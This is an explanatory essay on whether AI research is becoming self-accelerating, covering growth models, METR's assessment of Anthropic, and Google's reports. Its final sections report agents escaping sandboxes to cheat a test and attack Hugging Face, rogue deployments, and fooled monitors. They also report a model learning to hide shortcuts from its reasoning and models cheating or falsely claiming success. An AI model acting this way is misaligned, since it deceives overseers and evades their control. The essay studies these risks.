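The chess figure, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, points towards a fizzle. The other central estimates point towards acceleration, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The data are also indirect. For example, the vision estimate that Forethought relied on measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. It also used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for total research effort.

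Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 focuses on running costs. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. At those rates, the loop would only just sustain itself. But published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so 1.07 could easily be too high or too low.

Tadepalli's model also depends on more than efficiency. In the simple equation, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one, so some number of first-year computing students could outdo the researcher who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and adds a requirement that AI keep taking over tasks that only people could do, because those tasks would otherwise hold everything else back. The ratio for this second requirement is 3.45, well above 1, but its range is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22.

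When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. It mostly reflects uncertainty about efficiency. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

A different calculation suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured AI progress with an index that combines many tests into one score. They found that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From early 2025 to mid-2026, each point raised productivity by around 9%, even on the generous assumption that engineers at Anthropic were right to report a fourfold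 gain from using AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point has recently raised productivity more than the last, so the increase per point could still reach 15% soon.

This is consistent with Tadepalli's result, which concerns where the loop would lead if recent trends continued for long enough, because Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether it sustains itself now.

### Would compute run short?

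All these calculations leave out the compute that AI researchers would need for experiments and for training new models. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs the researchers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs.

The research group Epoch AI used this need for experiments to argue against an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), sets out the argument with a standard economic formula, in which a number called ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace another. If ρ is below zero, progress has a ceiling that extra labour cannot raise. Suppose research time is half thinking and half experiments, and neither can replace the other, which the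 formula represents with a ρ of −1. Even infinitely fast thinking would then only double the pace, because the experiments would take as long as before.

Economists have estimated a ρ of about −0.4 for American manufacturing. Epoch argued that if ρ were similar for AI research, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson calculates that progress could then never exceed about six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added. Even the tenfold speed-up in the 2025 argument would then require more chips.

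Davidson doesn't think factories are a good guide. The manufacturing data come from small changes in the balance between workers and machines, often no more than a factor of two, whereas automated research might increase labour many thousandfold. The data also cover adding workers, but not making them smarter or faster. And an AI company can often test an idea on a smaller model, which a washing-machine factory can't do by swapping in smaller machines.

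Davidson's best reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Davidson also points out that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade, even though companies could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. But the total supply of compute grew throughout that decade, so we can't tell from this record what would happen if it stopped growing.

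Some evidence also suggests that small experiments miss a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only in large models. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find excellent algorithms but lack the compute to benefit from them.

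Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, and at 0 there is no ceiling. Such a bottleneck would hardly matter early in an explosion but could stop it later. Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, defining one as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware.

Attempts to measure the bottleneck directly haven't settled the argument. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far labour could replace compute, using changes in their relative prices. In their later paper with Cunningham, they call those findings inconclusive.

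Compute can slow the loop even without a hard ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Whitfill, considers a case in which compute contributes about two thirds of research effort and labour one third. According to a summary posted with the essay, this cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1. In the worked example, dividing λ by three would reduce it from 0.5 to 0.17. With β still at 0.3, r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.87, turning the explosion into a fizzle.

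The essay proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. Companies could do this now, though it would be expensive. They would learn more about their own prospects from the results than from another estimate based on manufacturing.

Fixed compute is an artificial assumption, since companies keep buying chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include other industries and the money that growth makes available for research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But their simulation is simple and treats improvement as continuous, so Ord's objection applies to the singularity, even if growth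 did become very fast.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software improvement alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration. It gives better chip technology about 65% and greater chip production about 80%. These figures are judgements, but if they are roughly right, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also slower, because they need new machines and factories, which take longest to build.

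### The time between generations

Under Ord's model, a natural time to inspect AI systems seems to be after one generation has finished training and before it starts designing the next. This is an inference from the mathematics, as Ord does not discuss when people should inspect AI systems. If it is right, the time available for checks depends largely on how long training and experiments take.

A company might have a new system design its successor before reviewers had finished testing it. A long training run would still give the reviewers a second chance, because they could stop the run before the successor existed. Slow experiments would help in the same way, so the bottlenecks that might prevent an intelligence explosion would also give reviewers more time.

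The time between generations could shrink so gradually that nobody would notice when it became too short. If generations began at six months and each took 10% less time than the last, a generation would take only one month after 17 generations, a little over four years from the start. A four-week safety review would then take up nearly the whole cycle.

Even a constant generation time might not protect people for long, since the tests used to check new generations would go out of date faster and faster. In the example where each generation adds A², reviewers have a year to assess each generation. In the third year they have to judge a rise from 6 to 42, and in the fifth a rise from 1,806 to more than three million. A is only a number in a model, and no one knows what such a jump would mean in practice.

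A company could improve an existing model within hours by giving it better tools or a better scaffold, and inspectors who waited for the next training run would miss the change. If Ord is right that these gains soon run out, missing them might not matter much, but inspectors would still need a way to find out whether he is right.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. The more familiar doubling time, which is how long AI takes to become twice as good on some measure, would not be a substitute because it can fall either when generations arrive sooner or when each brings a bigger improvement. Reviewers need to know which is happening, since shorter generations require them to work faster and bigger improvements require better tests.

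Safety testing is part of the generation time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, lists the rising cost of validating new systems among the factors that could slow growth. A company in a race might find it easier to shorten the tests than the training run, which depends on the speed of its chips. A compulsory wait between models would remove that option.

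## How much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Ord suggested what governments should measure, but AI companies hold most of the data. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each released some in 2026. Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025, and AI is probably responsible for most of the change. In October, Google reported no significant speed-up, although its leaders have described it differently. People still direct the research at both companies, so recursion is not under way at either.

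### The code Claude writes

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

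Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had managed without them, and they did not bring its next model four years closer.

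Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the research speed-up from the eightfold figure. Suppose coding once took half a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. The real increase was eightfold, so either AI has sped up the other work too, or people now write far more code for each idea. The first possibility would matter much more for a recursion, but we can't tell which is right from the code figure alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

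Anthropic's tests of research skill show more about what people still contribute. In one, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. But people chose the goal and the scoring method in advance.

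Anthropic also tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. These moments favour the AI because Anthropic picked them for the researcher's mistakes. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. An AI that catches researchers' mistakes is valuable, but in a recursion there would be no human researcher to make the good choices.

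### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how fast the models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

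*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. But METR saw those models' benchmark scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Counting only from a model's public release would leave out any work it had already done inside the company, including work on its successor.

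The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the larger problem that the index has no natural unit. How much a model has improved when it moves from moderately hard tasks to the hardest ones depends on how much harder the hardest ones are. When METR changed its assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

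The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of METR's team still settled on an estimate of 2, partly because of evidence they could not publish, but said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

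A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it was. But the unreleased models suggest that the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate.

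METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, this means that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes other factors mattered more in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

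All of this applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, without that qualification. METR considers the link between performance on these tasks and broader real-world ability uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

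### The labour behind a doubling

Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than twice the research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the old pace, and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of the pace of algorithmic progress, so doubling that pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra roughly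 estimates that ten times the labour is needed.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, on average. Cotra notes that this closely matches her own figure. The polls are weak confirmation, though, because staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure could also be much too high or too low.

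The calculation makes the tenfold speed-up in the 2025 argument look harder to achieve. With the same half-and-half split, algorithms would have to improve 19 times as fast, which would take about 360 times the labour even if ideas didn't get harder to find. An assistant that makes each person ten times faster wouldn't provide that much labour, though a large AI workforce might.

Cotra expects the gains to compound as better models speed up the researchers further, and calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, they would lead to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it found.

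Some of these extrapolations are bolder than Jack Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz quotes one by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data and arrived at nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Sceptical forecasts have also proved too low recently. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But these trends come from research that people still direct, so they are weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose what to research. Anthropic's tests suggest AI is still weak at this.

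### Google's steady index

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant "end-to-end acceleration", meaning that the whole process from idea to finished model had not become much faster. Google had automated some parts of the research, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

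That same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting on recursive self-improvement, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). Brin described researchers and models working together on the next version. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement for Gemini, wrote that post-training (the later stages of training) had gone from needing chips to needing an allowance for using Argon.

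Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement with the faster launches, but did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

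Some of the conflict comes from how broadly people define recursive self-improvement. In the wide sense, it includes AI helping to debug and train its successor, even if the whole process gets no faster. 凤凰网 also cites a report by the company Gladstone AI in which most of the researchers interviewed, many of them at leading AI companies, expected recursive self-improvement to begin in three to twelve months. Brin thought it was already starting, but he and the researchers probably meant different things by the term.

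But better models and faster launches sound like acceleration. AI's contribution may have grown in the six weeks after the safety report, or the internal index may react slowly. Google also has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and confident in a newspaper. The number of releases doesn't show whether research sped up, because the four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth and could have come from one research effort. Nothing suggests that each one built the next, as generations do in Ord's model.

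### Four measures that do not compare

The companies' figures can all be right at once, because they describe different things.

| Measure | Reported figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic, most production code at Google | Who decided what the code should do |
| Volume of code | 8 times as much per engineer at Anthropic | Whether the extra code improved a model |
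| Code changes that need a person | About 88% at Google | How much the person did |
| Rise in a capability index | 1.9 times the old rate at Anthropic, steady at Google | Whether AI caused the change |

If an engineer asks an AI to change how a training run saves its data, and the AI writes every line, the change adds both to the share of code that AI writes and to the share that a person steered. If the engineer makes eight such changes a day, the volume of code would increase greatly, but the capability index may not rise at all if the next experiment still has to wait for chips.

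The capability index comes closest to measuring what matters for a recursion, but it measures progress regardless of whether people or AI did the research. A company could double its rate of progress by hiring well. In theory, it could also hand all its research to AI and progress no faster than before. A regulator who watched only for acceleration would miss that kind of recursion, even though humans no longer directed the research.

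Measurement is also becoming harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about public models in November. Earlier in the year, METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. When models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, their scores level off even if the models keep improving. Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching that point, so an index built on them could show progress slowing while it is speeding up.

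### A threshold met on expectation

As Cotra explains, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing risks from its models, sets two conditions for deciding when AI's help with research has become dangerous enough to need special attention. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

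In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

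The policy counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so the threshold is met either way. The wording lets Anthropic avoid confirming that progress has already doubled, perhaps for a technical reason. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If those rates differ, a doubling by METR's measure might not be one under the policy.

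Meeting the threshold did not halt development. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety criticised in November. METR calls the threshold an early warning, and it has worked as one in that investors and the public now know about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version of the filing as making "closing the loop" the core business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. A company with that plan has little reason to stop at the threshold.

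Anthropic did slow down a little. At the end of November, it announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The 14-day wait falls between the end of one model's training and its work on a successor, which is when Ord's model suggests that inspection would be most useful. But it is much shorter than the wait that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require, and a four-week safety review would be only half finished after 14 days.

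### What a government could find out

Anthropic's public statements have been less informative than its private ones. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

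In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the public version of the Risk Report could have assumed that the threshold was still some way off.

METR had also criticised the previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought this was happening. According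 to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the supporting evidence was not public, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR had more access for the November assessment, but the public faced the same difficulty. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need roughly these figures to test the growth models.

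Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The risk of speeding up other developers is a serious reason not to publish the evidence, but it does not justify withholding it from a government that could keep it secret. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

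An evaluator who depends on a company's permission is also in a weaker position than a government inspector would be. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. None of this shows that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR kept control of them. But the public has to trust its judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

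Even accurate information can arrive late. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate thirteen months later. Its verdict on the July models took just over sixteen weeks to reach the public. If each generation took 18 days, as in the example based on the 2025 argument, AI systems would have replaced themselves six times in that period.

A rival state would know even less. It could study the models that Anthropic releases, but METR's estimate depended partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Foreign analysts might conclude from the public models that progress had jumped once and then settled down, and from Brin's and Kavukcuoglu's remarks that Google had already started a recursion. Both conclusions could be wrong, and the analysts would have no reliable way to check.

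## Whether safeguards would hold from one AI generation to the next

Faster research would be less worrying if safeguards improved at the same rate. The 2025 argument relied on the premise that safeguards are too unreliable even for the first generation of a recursion, but offered little evidence for it. More evidence is available now because companies and outside investigators spent much of 2026 describing how safeguards had failed on current models and how people responded. Nobody has yet tried to maintain safeguards across several AI generations without people in charge. The leading proposal is for each generation to align the next, and the case for and against it still depends mostly on reasoning.

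### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to stop it from affecting anything outside. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the agents nonetheless used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

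METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the agents' attack on another company, using about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

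An unreleased model did nearly all of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. In a recursion, the systems designing their successors would probably also be internal ones that the public had never used. The trouble lasted longer than the week the investigators studied. OpenAI has said that agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. Its agreement with the investigators covered what the agents did and why, but not how well the safeguards had worked, so the investigators could not check OpenAI's account of the safeguards.

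OpenAI then widened its monitoring, which by 18 November covered most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company also acknowledged that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring inside the company. Probes read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond. Every step before the human response is automated, so OpenAI already relies heavily on AI to monitor its models.

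A new model can also fail in ways that tests designed for older models don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

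That safeguard evolved alongside the AI, as recommended in the 2025 argument, but it depended on people noticing the failures and having time to stop. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". According to Heath's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was still holding back a larger run. If a generation took 18 days, a two-week pause would take up most of that time.

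### What agents at four companies could do

METR had warned of something similar in May. Its Frontier Risk Report examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without people's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going once the company prioritised shutting it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

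METR was reassured partly because the agents were bad at some things. They could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. They did worse at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. But a company would want an AI researcher to have good strategic judgement, so this protection would probably weaken as AI got better at research.

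Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The July incident fits this pattern, but METR called the rogue deployments it thought possible "minimal", and the incident was much larger than that word suggests. OpenAI had set the agents running, so it was not quite a rogue deployment, but hundreds of them then cooperated on a project that nobody had authorised. METR's reassurance also depends on an active investigation, and a company has to suspect something before it investigates.

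METR reported that the companies' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality and testers could disable or fool some of them. METR was more optimistic about monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Current models reason in ordinary language when a problem is hard, and their design doesn't allow them to complete a long chain of reasoning without writing it out. An agent that is about to cheat will therefore often write that it plans to. This helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

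### Google's training error

An accident at Google shows how easily training can spoil that safeguard. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting credit for a task without doing it properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

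Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, quotes results from Google's safety report on a model whose reasoning was mistakenly left visible to the grading process during training. Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the mistake caused the change.

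If a sample of the model's early work contained 100 shortcuts and the number rose by the same 26%, a monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would go from missing about 11 shortcuts to missing about 46. But the reasoning would mention fewer shortcuts than before, so a company that judged the model by it would think the training had worked.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. Even at the end, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The safeguard therefore seems to work reasonably well if developers do not interfere with it. In a recursion, AI systems would design the training and could repeat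 the same mistake with each new generation, with fewer people who might recognise it.

Cheng gives another example of a weakness discovered late. Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model. Outsiders did not know this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. By the time researchers could test for it, Google had moved on to the next generation.

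### Having each AI align the next

Somebody has to keep repairing safeguards like these, and in a recursion people would probably be too slow. Automated alignment research would give most of the work to AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, set out a version of the plan in order to criticise it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The plan goes like this:

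1. A company builds an AI agent, Agent 0, that can do experiments in alignment. People satisfy themselves that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align a more capable successor, Agent 1.
3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
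4. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work. Part of its job is to help align and assess Agent 2.
5. Agent 2 does the same for Agent 3, and so on, with people doing a smaller share of the research each time.

Having each generation align the next is attractive because nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Agent 0 could not do that either, but it might be able to align something slightly more capable than itself. The plan therefore needs the gap between neighbouring generations to stay small. In Ord's model, generations can arrive at regular intervals while each improvement is far larger than the previous one, and a method that worked for small gaps might then fail.

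Because Agent 1 will help to assess Agent 2, an assessment of Agent 1 has to cover whether people will be able to judge its research, as well as whether it is scheming. Even an agent with entirely trustworthy aims could produce work too complicated for anyone to tell whether it was right.

In the early stages of automated research, people set the targets and interpret the results, and agents run the experiments. Anthropic's April project on weak supervisors was at this stage. Later, the agents would invent the methods and scores and write more and more of the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people who remain to a funding body that reads the results of its grants. If the agents invented a flawed score, every later study that tried to improve on it would inherit the flaw.

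### Errors that reviewers would miss

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The evidence could look convincing, and the company could put a misaligned AI to work because everyone has overlooked the same errors. They leave aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be scheming and sabotage the research, or the agents could find no way to align their successor, though in that case people would at least know not to go ahead.

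Much of alignment research has no answer that a reviewer can look up or test. Researchers can easily check whether a program runs, but they can't directly measure whether a powerful AI would misbehave when it had the chance to do serious harm, since giving it the chance would be too dangerous. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings. One problem with fixed tests is that a model may realise it is being tested.

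Other sciences have recovered from poor judgement. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light was carried by a substance called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give up the idea. They lost time but could go on doing physics. But a company that wrongly decides an advanced AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake, and may not be able to undo the damage.

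People make errors in alignment research too, so the objection to automating it has to be that errors would become harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this, and the most troubling is that agents rewarded for work that human reviewers approve learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, leaving the ones they tend to miss. More of this training could make the research look better without making it more reliable, much as Google's penalty made the reasoning look cleaner.

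Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may not think to check for such mistakes, and they would have little time to do so because agents produce research so quickly. Eventually the arguments for a successor's safety might rely on concepts that people cannot understand.

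On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and companies have since released newer models. But misbehaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and aligning a more capable successor would be a very hard task.

Many sound studies can still mislead if they all depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. If each paper had a 20% chance of missing a scheming successor, and the papers were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten relied on one theory of how AI agents behave, and there were a 10% chance that the theory was wrong in a way that made every paper miss the scheming, the chance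 that all ten would miss it would be at least one in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why many studies that share an assumption may be little better evidence than a few. Copies of the same agent, with the same training, would be especially likely to share assumptions.

Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope that they learn to make these judgements well too. But people couldn't confirm that they had, because people can't judge the harder work themselves. Another approach, known as scalable oversight, divides a hard question into parts that people can check. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim until their disagreement comes down to one point for a person to decide. Some of the parts would still require difficult judgements, and existing methods can't satisfactorily combine the answers when the evidence is correlated.

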